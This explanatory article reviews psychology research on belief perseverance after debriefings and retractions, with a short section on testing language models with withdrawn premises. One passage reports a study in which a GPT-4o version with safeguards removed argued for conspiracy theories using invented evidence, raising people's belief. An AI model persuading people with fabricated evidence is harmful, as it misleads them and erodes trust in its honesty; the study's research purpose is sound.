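# Belief perseverance: why beliefs outlast the evidence for them, in people and in language models

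## What it means for a belief to outlast its evidence

Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief, wholly or partly, after learning that the evidence for it was false or worthless. Suppose a student takes an unfamiliar test and the experimenter tells her that she did very well. Later, in what psychologists call a debriefing, he admits that he chose her score before she started and that it has nothing to do with her answers. She believes him. But when he asks how good she thinks she is at the task, she still rates herself higher than she would have if nobody had given her a score. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) reported this pattern in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, using a task in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones.

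Belief perseverance is usually defined as keeping a belief despite new information that "contradicts or disconfirms the basis of that belief", a definition that Siebert and Siebert (2023) take from an encyclopedia of social psychology in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*. The word "basis" matters because the student's case is narrower than what people ordinarily call clinging to a belief, which can mean any resistance to the facts. She has learned that one of her reasons for thinking well of her ability was unfounded, but nothing new about the ability itself.

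For a belief to outlast its evidence, the person must also have understood and believed the debriefing. Someone who suspects that the experimenter told the truth at first and is lying now has an ordinary reason to keep the belief. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) checked for this in *Perseverance of Social Theories*. They gave Stanford undergraduates two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, and then revealed that the cases were fictitious. In final interviews, every student could describe the debriefing accurately and none voiced any suspicion of it. They thought it had little bearing on their current beliefs about firefighters.

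### Undermining a reason and rebutting a conclusion

New information can count against a belief itself or against the reason for it. Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a distant field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The owner tells her that there are no sheep in the field, which rebuts her conclusion by giving her a reason to think it false. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red and concludes that they are red. The superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. This undermines the visitor's reason for the belief, though the widgets may still be red. Both examples come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*.

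The distinction goes back to the philosopher John Pollock, who called undermining "undercutting". In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) defined the two in terms of a reason P for a conclusion Q. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny Q. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that P would be true only if Q were. *Problems for Credulism*, which uses the term "undermining evidence", gives the everyday example of learning that your informant was just guessing.

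The debriefing undermines the student's opinion of herself but does not rebut it. To rebut it, the experimenter would have to give her a fair test and show her a bad result. How much she should lower her opinion after the debriefing depends on her other evidence. If she has done well at similar tasks before, those successes still count. The philosopher Matthew McGrath describes defeat in general as leaving the original ground in place but stopping it from justifying the belief. The student still remembers hearing that she did well, but that memory no longer justifies her opinion of herself.

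### Four findings that resemble one another

Stubbornness about evidence takes several forms in the experimental literature, and the experiments behind them measure different things.

Researchers studying perseverance after discrediting ask people for their opinion on the matter itself, such as how good they are at a task or whether risk-takers make good firefighters. They compare the answers with what the same people thought beforehand, or with the answers of a group that never received the false evidence. Some also compare two debriefed groups that had seen evidence for opposite conclusions. If the debriefing had worked completely, the two groups would agree. Anderson and colleagues' groups still disagreed, so at least one of them had to be wrong.

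The continued influence effect occurs when a claim, usually from a news report of an event, keeps affecting people's reasoning after it has been retracted. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, used a typical scenario, in which a waterworks shuts down because of dead fish in the water. The report blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals and then withdraws the accusation. Researchers measure how far readers still agree with the accusation or draw inferences from it, such as that the company should take responsibility. Comparing these readers with a group who never saw the claim shows whether the retraction removed its influence. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, made this comparison in three experiments, using lists of things that a man called John had done. Some people read a claim of misconduct, such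 as that he had slept with his best friend's wife, and then a retraction. Others read the claim without a retraction, and the rest read something neutral in its place. The misconduct differed between experiments, and the retracted claim continued to affect people's view of John in only one of the three.

Siebert and Siebert distinguish continued influence from perseverance by what researchers ask participants: inferences about an event for continued influence, and opinions on an issue for perseverance. This is more a difference of method than of kind, and they add that newer work on continued influence often ignores it.

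Backfire is the much stronger claim that a correction leaves people believing a false claim more firmly than if they had seen no correction. The comparison group is therefore people who saw the false claim and nothing after it. The 2025 article *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* reviews the worry that corrections might backfire because they have to repeat the falsehood, and repetition makes a claim feel true. Experimenters have tried and failed to reproduce this particular effect.

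Psychologists use "conservatism" to mean under-reaction to good evidence, measured against a calculation rather than against another group of people. Ward Edwards described the classic experiment in 1968. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. You draw from one of them without knowing which, putting each chip back, and twelve draws give eight reds and four blues. Each red multiplies the odds that you have the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue divides them by the same amount, so the four extra reds bring the odds to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. That is a probability of roughly 0.97, but most people gave an answer near 0.7.

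Conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little in response to evidence, does not by itself predict perseverance. Much of a belief survives only if the false evidence shifts it more than the discrediting shifts it back, but a student who under-reacted to all evidence would have under-reacted to the invented score as well as to the debriefing.

### Why experimenters discredit all of the evidence

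Anderson and colleagues started from the problem that nobody knows how much people ought to change their minds in everyday disputes, so nobody can say that they change them too little. A friend who reads your article on capital punishment and shifts her view slightly may have shifted it by exactly the right amount. This problem seems to disappear when all the evidence behind a belief turns out to be fictitious. They wrote that most judges would then agree that "my belief ought to revert to its original state". An experimenter who invents the evidence and later admits that it was invented therefore knows the right answer without working out how strong the evidence was. The standard has its critics, and Anderson and colleagues themselves allowed that false data can remind a person of true facts that she had overlooked.

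The "original state" is the baseline, meaning what comparable people believe if they never received the discredited evidence. Suppose that students who got a high score and then a debriefing rate themselves 7 out of 10 on average. We can't interpret that figure without a baseline, because people may think rather well of themselves anyway. If students who never got a score also average 7, the debriefing worked perfectly. But suppose the students without a score average 5, and a third group, who got the high score but no debriefing, average 8. Then an average of 5 in the debriefed group would mean that the debriefing worked perfectly, 8 would mean that it had no effect, and anything in between would mean that it worked partially.

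| Debriefed group's average | Reading, with a baseline of 5 and an uncorrected group at 8 |
|---|---|
| 5 | Full return to baseline |
| 7 | Partial perseverance: the debriefing removed one of the three added points |
| 8 | Complete perseverance |
| 9 | Backfire |

A score of 7 is a long way from backfire. The debriefing pushed people in the right direction and stopped short.

The firefighter experiment shows how a belief can persist even when people's answers look neutral. Anderson and colleagues asked students how much more often successful firefighters would choose the risky option on a questionnaire than failed ones. Ten students who had read no cases put the difference at 25.5 percentage points, apparently because most people expect firefighters to be bold. Students who had read cases favouring caution, and had then learned that the cases were fictitious, put it at −1.3, nearly 27 points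 below where they should have been. Debriefed students who had read cases favouring risk put it at 36.0, only about 10 points too high. All these distances are rough because the control group had only ten students.

Researchers can also use a person's own earlier opinion as the baseline. Siebert and Siebert (2024), in *Enhancing misinformation correction*, showed 876 young adults in Britain a made-up blog article claiming that companies with remote workers are more productive. Average agreement with that view rose from 4.08 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale, then fell to 4.62 after the retraction, which removed about a quarter of the shift. Because the study measured the same people each time, it could also track individuals, and 42% were at least half a point above their starting opinion both after the article and after the retraction. That percentage calls for some caution because the researchers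 changed the questions each time, to stop people from merely repeating themselves, and because anyone whose first score happened to be low would look like a case of perseverance at both later readings.

To tell whether a falsehood still has an effect after a correction, researchers compare people who received the correction with people who never saw the falsehood. To tell whether the correction helped, they also need a group that saw the falsehood but received no correction. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (2021) calls using both comparisons the "dual baseline" approach. The two can give different results. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) exposed people to false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Compared with a placebo group that never saw the claims, vaccine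 hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among people who had not been debriefed before answering. It was 8.4 points higher among those who had received a standard debriefing, so the claims still had an effect after it. The 5.9-point difference between the two exposed groups was not statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether the debriefing helped.

A full return to baseline does not show that a discredited claim has lost its influence. Clayton and colleagues brought people back to baseline with a fuller debriefing, which included a fact-check of the false claim and a box that participants had to tick to affirm that they had seen false information. But a fact-check both undermines the claim and supplies reasons for the opposite view, and these reasons can bring the average down to baseline while the discredited claim is still pulling it up. Clayton and colleagues also left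 open whether the change was sincere or would last.

### The same question for language models

A user can put a language model in a situation like the student's. The user gives it some facts and a question, and it produces an answer with reasons. The user then withdraws one of the facts, or shows that a reason was false, and asks again to see whether the answer changes. These experiments use only the model's answers, so researchers can run them without settling whether the model believes anything in the way the student does.

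In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) built a very simple version in which the rule is to choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody does. A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority, so the answer is B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority. This is pure undermining, because it removes a premise without asserting the opposite. B is still the right choice, now because of the highest score, and Park and colleagues call this an answer-preserving case. If A had the highest score, the withdrawal would make A correct, which is an answer-changing case. A fair test has to include both, because a model that always repeated its answer would pass every answer-preserving case, and a model that dropped its answer at any sign of doubt could appear to revise well in the answer-changing cases.

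Researchers can compare a model's answer to such a puzzle with the answer that the remaining facts support, which anyone can work out. They can also start the same model afresh without the withdrawn fact, which gives a cleaner baseline than psychologists can get, because a student who has learned a fact can't be reset.

A model's stated grounds are the reasons it gives for an answer, which may not be what produced the answer. Its chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before the final answer. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of texts. This can put a claim into the model itself, so a user cannot withdraw the claim by pointing to a line in the conversation.

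Every test of this kind is complicated by the possibility that the reasons a model gives for an answer are not the ones that produced it. If they aren't, refuting them removes nothing the answer depended on, and an unchanged answer is not a sign of perseverance. The same problem arises with people. The student may have thought herself perceptive for years and mentioned the high score only because it came to mind when somebody asked her why.

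## Experiments with false test scores and other deceptions later revealed

Psychologists first tested debriefings out of concern for their participants. By the 1960s many experiments depended on lying to people, sometimes about their own abilities, and researchers trusted a conversation at the end to undo the effects of the deception. Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, traces the first published use of "debriefing" in psychology to Stanley Milgram's defense of his obedience experiments, in which volunteers thought they were giving another man electric shocks. The word came from the British military, which used it for questioning pilots after missions.

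In 1967, Elaine Walster and colleagues wrote that most experimenters were convinced a thorough debriefing would return a person to his "preexperimental state", and they tested this belief directly. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) count the 1967 experiment among several early ones in which a standard debriefing generally failed to undo a deception completely. In 1975, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard turned this ethical problem into a way of studying belief.

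### The suicide-note experiments

Ross and colleagues needed a task on which people would have little idea how well they were doing. They gave each participant 25 pairs of suicide notes, each containing one real note and one invented one, and asked her to pick out the real ones. They presented this as a test of social sensitivity. The experimenter then told her that she had got 24, 17 or 10 right, a score he had chosen before she began.

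After the debriefing, she estimated on a questionnaire how well she had really done, how well she would do on more notes of the same kind, and how good she was at such tasks.

The experimenters assigned the scores at random, so the groups had about the same ability on average. But women told they had succeeded still thought more highly of their ability than women told they had failed did.

The first experiment used 60 female high school students. The second used 144 female undergraduates and added observers, who watched and overheard the false feedback and the debriefing. The observers then gave their own opinion of the woman doing the task, whom the researchers called the actor. The second experiment also compared two kinds of debriefing. In an outcome debriefing, the experimenter said only that the score was false. In a process debriefing, he also explained how a first impression can persist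 after the evidence for it is gone.

Ross and colleagues found that both actors and observers kept much of their first impression after the outcome debriefing. The process debriefing generally removed the actors' mistaken views of themselves, but Ross and colleagues did not claim that it worked as generally for the observers, who had overheard the same explanation.

Vanity might lead a woman to keep believing her own high score, but it can't explain why an observer with nothing at stake goes on thinking her perceptive. Self-regard may still have some influence. In a 2008 experiment by Guenther and Alicke, which Miketta describes, people held on to a retracted success as much as their observers did, but after a retracted failure, their opinion of themselves recovered more than the observers' opinion of them.

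All the participants in the 1975 experiments were young women, and dividing 144 people by role, score and type of debriefing left small groups. The experiments are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it is.

### Successes and failures without a lie to confess

Greenspan and Loftus mention that participants' distrust of the experimenter's confession is a persistent problem with debriefings. Two later studies by the same group of researchers avoided this problem by moving outside the usual debriefing setting.

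Jennings, Lepper and Ross (1981) found that people's mistaken impressions of how persuasive they were also persisted. In a study by Lepper, Ross and Lau (1986), high school students who watched a clear filmed lesson on a new kind of problem did well, while those who watched a confusing one did badly. The students kept treating their results as a sign of their ability even when the quality of the film plainly explained those results.

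These students' results were real, but a student who failed later learned that her failure was weak evidence of her ability. This is a pure case of undermining, and it resembles what happens to a pupil who discovers years later that she had a bad mathematics teacher. Because the results were real, distrust of the experimenter is unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, a student who had a confusing lesson has learned less, so she has good reason to expect trouble with the next problem of the same kind. Her opinion of her underlying ability is therefore a cleaner measure of perseverance than her expectations about the next problem.

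### Whether participants knew enough about the test

An outcome debriefing tells participants that their scores were false, but not that the test was bogus. A participant can still believe that telling real notes from fake ones measures something, and that she has some idea of how she did because certain notes seemed obviously genuine. In *The perseverance effect in the debriefing paradigm* (2007), McFarland, Cheam and Buehler used a revised outcome debriefing in which the experimenter said that both the test and the score were bogus. This worked better than the standard version, although it didn't teach participants how beliefs persist.

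The 2007 result suggests that people in the 1975 experiments still had some evidence for their beliefs after learning that their scores were false, although the usual reading was that they kept those beliefs after losing all the evidence. They still remembered taking the test, and nobody had told them to disregard those memories. The memories can't justify the gap between the groups, because only chance had decided who was told they had done well. But the score may have affected what they remembered. Someone who hears that she got 24 out of 25 is likely to remember her choices as easy, and as long as she thinks the test is genuine, that memory counts as evidence of skill. She may have sincerely given up the score without being able to tell how much it had shaped her other memories.

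The revised debriefing does not remove every effect of a deception. Miketta used it after a virtual ball game in which the other players, supposedly real people, left the participant out. Participants' mood stayed low after the debriefing, and some of the effects lasted for hours. In five further experiments she threatened people's self-esteem, for example with negative feedback, and the ill effects lasted a day or more. Low mood is weak evidence of a surviving belief, because a person who fully accepts that the other players did not exist still had the unpleasant experience of being left out. Even without deception, people in Miketta's third project who had watched very distressing film clips still reported some after-effects three weeks later.

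Nobody appears to have published a large preregistered replication of the 1975 experiments, in which the researchers publicly commit to their methods and analysis before collecting the data. Miketta cites smaller studies by Fleming and Arrowood (1979), Davies (1982), and Guenther and Alicke (2008) as evidence that the effects of false feedback last after it is retracted. Several laboratories have therefore found the pattern, but the best recent evidence on debriefing comes from experiments with other kinds of falsehood.

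### Naming the false detail

In a study of eyewitness memory, Greenspan and Loftus showed 373 undergraduates a 45-second video of a theft and then asked questions about it, some of which contained false details. These questions described a woman's gray jacket as red and said the thief had taken a camera instead of a wallet. A research assistant then told the misled students that the study had contained misinformation and explained why. About five days later, 75% of those who had accepted the red jacket still did, as did 63% of those who had accepted the camera.

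This is weaker evidence of perseverance than it appears, because the debriefing did not say which details were false. A student who learns that some questions were misleading, but doesn't suspect the one about the jacket, has no particular reason to change her answer.

In a second experiment, with 439 students, Greenspan and Loftus therefore added an enhanced debriefing. It explained how memory errors arise, assured the students that such errors are normal, and named one of the two false details, the stolen camera. The table gives the share of students who had accepted a false detail at first and still chose it about a week later.

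| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red jacket (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Stolen camera (named only in the enhanced debriefing) | 76% | 65% | 18% |

The 18% figure is based on fewer than thirty people, but the drop is very large. The figure is also close to what ordinary error would produce, because 10% of the students in that group who had not chosen the camera at first chose it a week later.

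The jacket result is relevant to process debriefing. Students who read the enhanced version learned how false memories form, but this made no noticeable difference to a false memory that nobody had pointed out to them. The comparison is inexact, because Ross and colleagues explained how beliefs survive the loss of their evidence, not how memory errors arise. Still, the jacket result suggests that general knowledge of a bias does little for people who don't know where to apply it.

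### Invented childhood events and invented news

Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, wrote each of 123 participants a false story about getting lost in a shop at the age of five, using details from a relative, nearly always the mother. They mixed the story with three true events and interviewed each participant twice about all four. By the end, 13.8% said they remembered getting lost, and another 52% believed it had happened but did not remember it.

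The interviewer then said which event was false and explained that the researchers, not the relative, had made it up. Belief fell immediately to 6.8%, and was 8% among the 101 people who answered a survey three days later. Memories declined more slowly, from 13.8% to 11% after the debriefing and to 6% at the follow-up.

Of the thirteen people who still remembered the event just after the debriefing, nine no longer believed it had happened. Psychologists call this a nonbelieved memory. In a famous example, the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget could still picture his nanny fighting off a kidnapper long after learning that she had invented the incident. A researcher who asked only whether people remembered an event would wrongly count such cases as belief perseverance.

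Even the last 7% or so may not be perseverance, because small children do get lost in shops and the experiment had no control group that never heard the story. Of the eight people who still believed it, four thought their relative was mistaken, and nobody accused the experimenter of lying. One of the other four said it was "the type of thing that would have happened". Three days later, only two people both remembered and believed the event, and both seemed to be thinking of a different occasion. The size of the drop in belief is also uncertain. When Greene and colleagues asked people whether they had exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer, 17% said definitely or probably yes, so some of the original belief may have been politeness.

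In an earlier study by Oeberst and colleagues, interviewers explained in general terms, before giving a full debriefing, that memories can come from photographs or family stories and that people reconstruct the past when they recall it. Among participants who had been under heavy pressure to remember, the rate of false memories fell from 56% to 23%. But about 60% still accepted that the event had happened.

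Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, tested a specific debriefing on fake news. In May 2020, they recruited readers of an Irish news site and showed each of them two of four invented stories about COVID-19, such as a study finding that heavy coffee drinkers had milder symptoms. Immediately afterwards, they showed the two stories again, said they had made them up, and added some true information on the subject. A week later, 1,547 people rated the truthfulness of all four stories from 0 to 100. The stories they had seen before averaged 18.9, and the unfamiliar ones averaged 22.1.

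On that comparison, the debunked stories had kept no extra credibility. But everyone in the study had recently learned that these researchers made up news stories, which would have made them wary of the unfamiliar ones too. A group without a debriefing would have helped, but Greene and Murphy deliberately left one out because they did not want to send anyone away misinformed during a pandemic.

The most widely believed story was that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that misused Facebook users' data. About 28% of readers believed it at the start, against fewer than 10% for each of the others. After a second debriefing at the end of the follow-up, 21.6% still said they believed it, compared with 5% to 7% for the others. Readers may well have had their own reasons to distrust a government app, and the debriefing did nothing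 to remove those.

### Debriefing people whom an AI has misled

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, went much further than a short notice at the end. They asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against the theory and was allowed to invent evidence. The first experiment used 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale among those who heard the case for the theory.

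These participants were then debriefed in two stages. First they read that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and was told to identify and rebut every false claim in it. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In a second experiment, with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o as persuader, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

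The starting level is a poor standard for judging this debriefing, even though belief fell below it. Like the fact-check that Clayton and colleagues used, the second conversation also gave people reasons to reject the theory, and these could have hidden any surviving effect of the false case. A better comparison is with the people who heard only arguments against the theory. Their belief fell by 12.1 points in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second. People who heard the false case and then its correction therefore ended up believing the theory more than people who never heard the false case.

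That gap of six to ten points isn't a clean measure of perseverance, because the model arguing against a theory was told to make the strongest case it could, while the correcting model was told only to address particular false claims. Even so, the gap means that a final score below the starting level doesn't rule out perseverance. Costello and colleagues also took the last measurement right after the correction, so nobody knows how participants would have answered a week later.

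In their fourth experiment, they gave the corrective conversation to both groups, including people whom a model had argued out of a conspiracy theory. Those people's belief in the theory stayed low. That was mostly the right outcome, since about nine in ten of the theories were false, and a bad argument against a false theory doesn't make the theory more likely.

### What makes a debriefing work

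How well debriefing works may depend partly on the subject. Clayton and colleagues ran one experiment with 1,739 people on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. Standard debriefings worked more consistently against these myths, with every estimate pointing towards more accurate beliefs, but were much less effective against political falsehoods. Claims about election fraud did not shift beliefs in the sample as a whole, but among Republicans the debriefing failed on several measures.

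Clayton and colleagues suggest that people hold stronger beliefs about partisan matters to begin with, which fits the contact-tracing story. If so, a belief that seems to survive being discredited is sometimes an older belief that the falsehood strengthened rather than created. The evidence is only suggestive, because the myths and the political claims were tested in separate experiments that recruited participants differently.

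Debriefing people sooner does not seem to be enough. When Clayton and colleagues debriefed people immediately after asking about their beliefs, it helped only Democrats. In 1985, Daniel Wegner and colleagues warned people before giving them the false score, but even that did not fully protect them. The fuller debriefing, with its fact-check and box to tick, improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale in two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. Because the fuller debriefing changed several things at once, it is impossible to tell how much the fact-check and the box each contributed.

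The best-supported part of an effective debriefing is telling people exactly which claim was false. When Greenspan and Loftus identified only one of two false details in a debriefing, the same students stopped believing that detail but kept believing the other. McFarland and colleagues found that it also helps to correct beliefs that support the claim, such as the belief that the test was genuine. Adding true information probably changes beliefs more than either kind of correction.

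Many participants in misinformation experiments may never be told which claims were false. Greene and Murphy cite a review of six years of published misinformation experiments, in which fewer than a quarter of the papers reported debriefing people about the specific falsehoods they had seen.

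## Experiments on why discredited beliefs persist

People who understand and accept a debriefing often keep part of the belief that the false evidence gave them. One influential explanation is that people look for the causes of what they are told, and the causes they find still seem plausible after the evidence is discredited. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a scientist who has explained why early humans might have lived in a certain region. Suppose she reasoned that the region had fresh water and plenty of game. If the fossils that prompted her explanation turn out to be worthless, the region still has both, so she will go on thinking that early humans probably lived there.

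### The firefighter experiments

Anderson and colleagues tested this idea with the invented firefighters. Each student read a booklet about two of them, one who had succeeded in the job and one who had failed. It gave a few details irrelevant to ability, such as hobbies and marital status, and then each firefighter's answers to five problems from a "Risky-Conservative Choice Test". Each problem offered a bold option and a cautious one. The successful firefighter preferred the bold options in half of the booklets and the cautious ones in the other half.

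The first experiment used 70 students. Sixty of them read a pair of cases, said what relationship they saw, and wrote a page explaining it. Forty of them then read a detailed debriefing. They learned that the experimenters had invented the evidence, had shown other students evidence for the opposite relationship, and did not know which relationship was true. The other twenty got no debriefing. The remaining ten students were a control group and read no cases.

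Everyone then answered three sets of questions anonymously. The debriefing asked students to go by their own beliefs instead of the invented cases. Students estimated what percentage of successful and unsuccessful firefighters' choices would be risky, first on the whole test and then on five new problems. They also saw one answer from each of four new trainees and predicted whether each would succeed. The trainee score runs from −4 to 4 and the other two from −100 to 100. Positive scores mean that students associated risk-taking with success.

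| Average answer | Bold cases, no debriefing | Bold cases, debriefing | No cases | Cautious cases, debriefing | Cautious cases, no debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 51.8 | 36.0 | 25.5 | −1.3 | −14.2 |
| Four new trainees | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| Five new problems | 41.8 | 31.7 | 19.4 | −5.5 | −10.9 |

The debriefing moved every average towards the control group's, but not very far. Across the whole test, the gap between students who had read opposite cases was 66.0 points without a debriefing and 37.3 with one. When Anderson and colleagues combined the three measures into one score, the reduction was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore clear evidence that beliefs survived the debriefing, but not that the debriefing had any effect.

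The students based these beliefs on just two firefighters, who could not have established a general relationship even if they had been real. Most of the students probably cared little about the answer. Beliefs can evidently persist without strong evidence or strong feelings.

The students wrote two kinds of explanations. Some gave a general reason, often as a short story. In one, the successful firefighter risks the fire to save people, while the unsuccessful one avoids danger and lives are lost. In the opposite story, the successful firefighter weighs the risks before acting, while the unsuccessful one rushes in and endangers everybody. Other students just described the two cases again, saying that the better firefighter had chosen more of the bold options, or fewer.

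Students who had given general reasons for the relationship kept more of their belief after the debriefing than those who had described the two people. The causal account would predict this, because a general reason can still support the belief after students learn that the people were fictitious, while a description of those people cannot. This is only a correlation, though. Students who already found the relationship convincing may have found it easier to give a general reason.

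### The effect of writing an explanation

In the first experiment, everyone who read the cases also explained them, so Anderson and colleagues ran a second experiment in which only some students wrote explanations. Of the 62 students who took part, 60 finished, in six groups of ten. All sixty read a pair of cases, so this experiment, unlike the first, had no control group without cases. Twenty students wrote no explanation and got no debriefing, twenty got only the debriefing, and twenty wrote an explanation and then got the debriefing.

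| Average answer | No debriefing | Debriefing only | Explanation, then debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test, bold cases | 54.0 | 39.5 | 39.0 |
| Whole test, cautious cases | −57.4 | −14.0 | −35.3 |
| Four new trainees, bold cases | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Four new trainees, cautious cases | −3.0 | −0.6 | −2.8 |
| Five new problems, bold cases | 42.1 | 26.1 | 37.1 |
| Five new problems, cautious cases | −38.5 | −9.9 | −30.5 |

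The simplest way to read these figures is to compare the gaps between students who had read opposite cases, which needs no control group. For the whole test:

- With no debriefing, the gap was 54.0 − (−57.4) = 111.4 points.
- With a debriefing only, it was 39.5 − (−14.0) = 53.5 points, or 48% of 111.4.
- With an explanation and then a debriefing, it was 39.0 − (−35.3) = 74.3 points, or 67% of 111.4.

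On this measure, about half of the cases' effect survived the debriefing, or about two-thirds if students had first explained the cases. For the five new problems, 45% survived without an explanation and 84% with one. For the four trainees, the figures were 15% and 73%, and the 15% was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Writing an explanation significantly increased perseverance on the combined score, but on the whole-test measure alone, the difference between 48% and 67% was not statistically significant. Perseverance was also significant on the combined score among participants who wrote no explanation, so people do not need to be told to explain the evidence to keep believing what it suggested. Those participants may still have explained the evidence to themselves.

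These percentages are much less precise than they look. Students in both experiments wrote an explanation and then got a debriefing, but the whole-test gap between them was 37.3 points in the first and 74.3 in the second. The second experiment's debriefing was, if anything, more thorough, because it described everything about the firefighters as invented. In the first experiment, some students heard that only the firefighters' answers were made up, and others that only their success or failure was. A difference this large is not very surprising with groups of ten or twenty.

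The second experiment also lacked a group who explained the cases and got no debriefing, so we can't tell whether writing the explanation made the belief harder to remove or strengthened it beforehand. If it had widened the gap to about 155 points before the debriefing, the 74.3 points left afterward would again be 48%, and the debriefing would have worked equally well on both groups. Students in the first experiment who explained the cases and got no debriefing were only 66.0 points apart, which doesn't suggest such a large increase, but they were different students. Either way, the students who wrote an explanation ended up further apart than those who didn't.

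On the full test, nearly all the extra perseverance from writing an explanation came from students who had read the cautious cases. Students who had read the bold cases ended at 39.0 with an explanation and 39.5 without one. On the other two measures, writing made some difference in both groups, but again more among those who had read the cautious cases. Writing may have had more effect on them because most people already expect firefighters to be bold and can say why, while a reason to prefer caution takes some thought. The groups were very small, so this pattern is at most a hint.

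### Commitment, memory and available arguments

People who write a page in support of a claim might stick to it because they have put effort into it and want to be consistent, not because they have thought about causes. The students had also rated the relationship in the two cases before they learned that the cases were false, so they might have felt bound by their earlier answer.

Anderson and colleagues thought this unlikely. They had asked only what the two cases showed, not what the student believed about firefighters in general, and an earlier unpublished experiment by Anderson and Ross had found perseverance without asking that question. Students who merely redescribed the cases had spent as much time and effort on the writing but did not seem to persevere more because of it, which suggests that effort alone was not enough.

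False evidence could also affect what people remember. A student who reads about a bold and successful firefighter may recall a real news story about a daring rescue. After the debriefing, she discards the invented case but still has the news story as evidence. Anderson and colleagues mentioned this possibility but could not test it, because they had no record of what came to their students' minds. Their results do rule out one version of it, in which beliefs persist because people remember their own performance. Participants in the suicide-note experiments could remember making choices and finding some of them easy, but the firefighter students had no performance of their own to remember, and their beliefs still persisted.

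Memories and explanations may both work by supplying arguments for one side. Anderson, New and Speer (1985), in *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, proposed that a person's belief depends on how easily the arguments for each side come to mind. Participants read cases favouring either boldness or caution, and half of them got a debriefing. The participants stated their own beliefs and then wrote explanations for both possible relationships, which the researchers used to measure the arguments available to each person.

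The debriefed groups still disagreed, and the arguments they produced tended to support their beliefs. Among people who had read the same cases and had the same treatment, those with more arguments available for a relationship also tended to believe in it more. But when the researchers adjusted for these arguments statistically, part of the difference in belief remained, so the availability of arguments did not account for all of the perseverance.

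This analysis could overstate or understate the role of arguments. People wrote the arguments after stating their beliefs, so some may have found more arguments for boldness because they already believed in it, which would make the arguments look more important than they were. On the other hand, a few written paragraphs imperfectly record what a person can think of, so some of the effect would go unexplained even if arguments were the whole cause. The experiment supports the idea that available arguments matter but doesn't show how much.

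### Protecting one's self-image

Vanity can't explain the observers' beliefs in the suicide-note experiments. It can't explain the firefighter results either, because nobody's self-image depended on whether bold firefighters do better than cautious ones.

The motive to think well of oneself may still change how much of a belief survives. If it were the main cause of perseverance, people in Guenther and Alicke's 2008 experiment should have held on to their own false successes more firmly than observers did, but they didn't. The motive had an effect only after failure, where it helped people discard an unfounded belief, though for the wrong reason. It also doesn't explain why people keep part of a low opinion of themselves once the basis for it has gone.

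In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2019) also found that positive feedback has a persistent effect on people's beliefs about themselves. This differs from belief perseverance because the feedback was never withdrawn, and people can reasonably keep a belief whose evidence still stands.

### Denials that come before the falsehood

People need time to construct causal explanations, and a debriefing usually comes after they have had that time. In *The Transparency of Denial* (1985), Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff told some of their 92 students, before giving them a score, that it would be false. The score still shifted these students' estimates of how well they had done, but not their ratings of their ability.

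The word "transparency" suggests how this might happen. To understand the statement "you did not really get 24 right", a listener has to think of getting 24 right. She may then fail to connect the denial firmly with that thought, so the thought of a high score keeps influencing her. This could happen even if she remembers the denial. The firefighter students could all describe their debriefing accurately afterwards, but their answers still differed.

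This is a problem for the causal account if it is meant to cover every case. A student who knows in advance that her score will be meaningless has nothing to explain, yet the score still shifts her estimate of how many answers she got right. A simpler reason may be anchoring. She may start from the number she has just heard and adjust too little, which can happen even with numbers that people know to be irrelevant.

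The ability ratings, however, fit the causal account fairly well. A student who infers high ability from a high score has to suppose that the ability produced the score. Students who knew from the start that the score was false had no reason to suppose this, and their ratings of their ability did not shift. In the suicide-note experiments, people believed their false scores for a while, and the scores did affect how they rated their ability. Together, the results suggest that a denied statement can influence a closely related guess by itself, but that it affects wider conclusions only if people have first believed or explained it.

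This reading has two weak points. An experiment with 92 students could easily miss a modest effect on ability ratings, so finding no shift is not strong evidence that there was no effect. People can also explain things they do not believe, and Lee Ross and colleagues found in 1977 that explaining a possible event in someone's life makes the event seem more likely. Warning students in advance that a score is false removes the usual reason for explaining it, but they could still do so.

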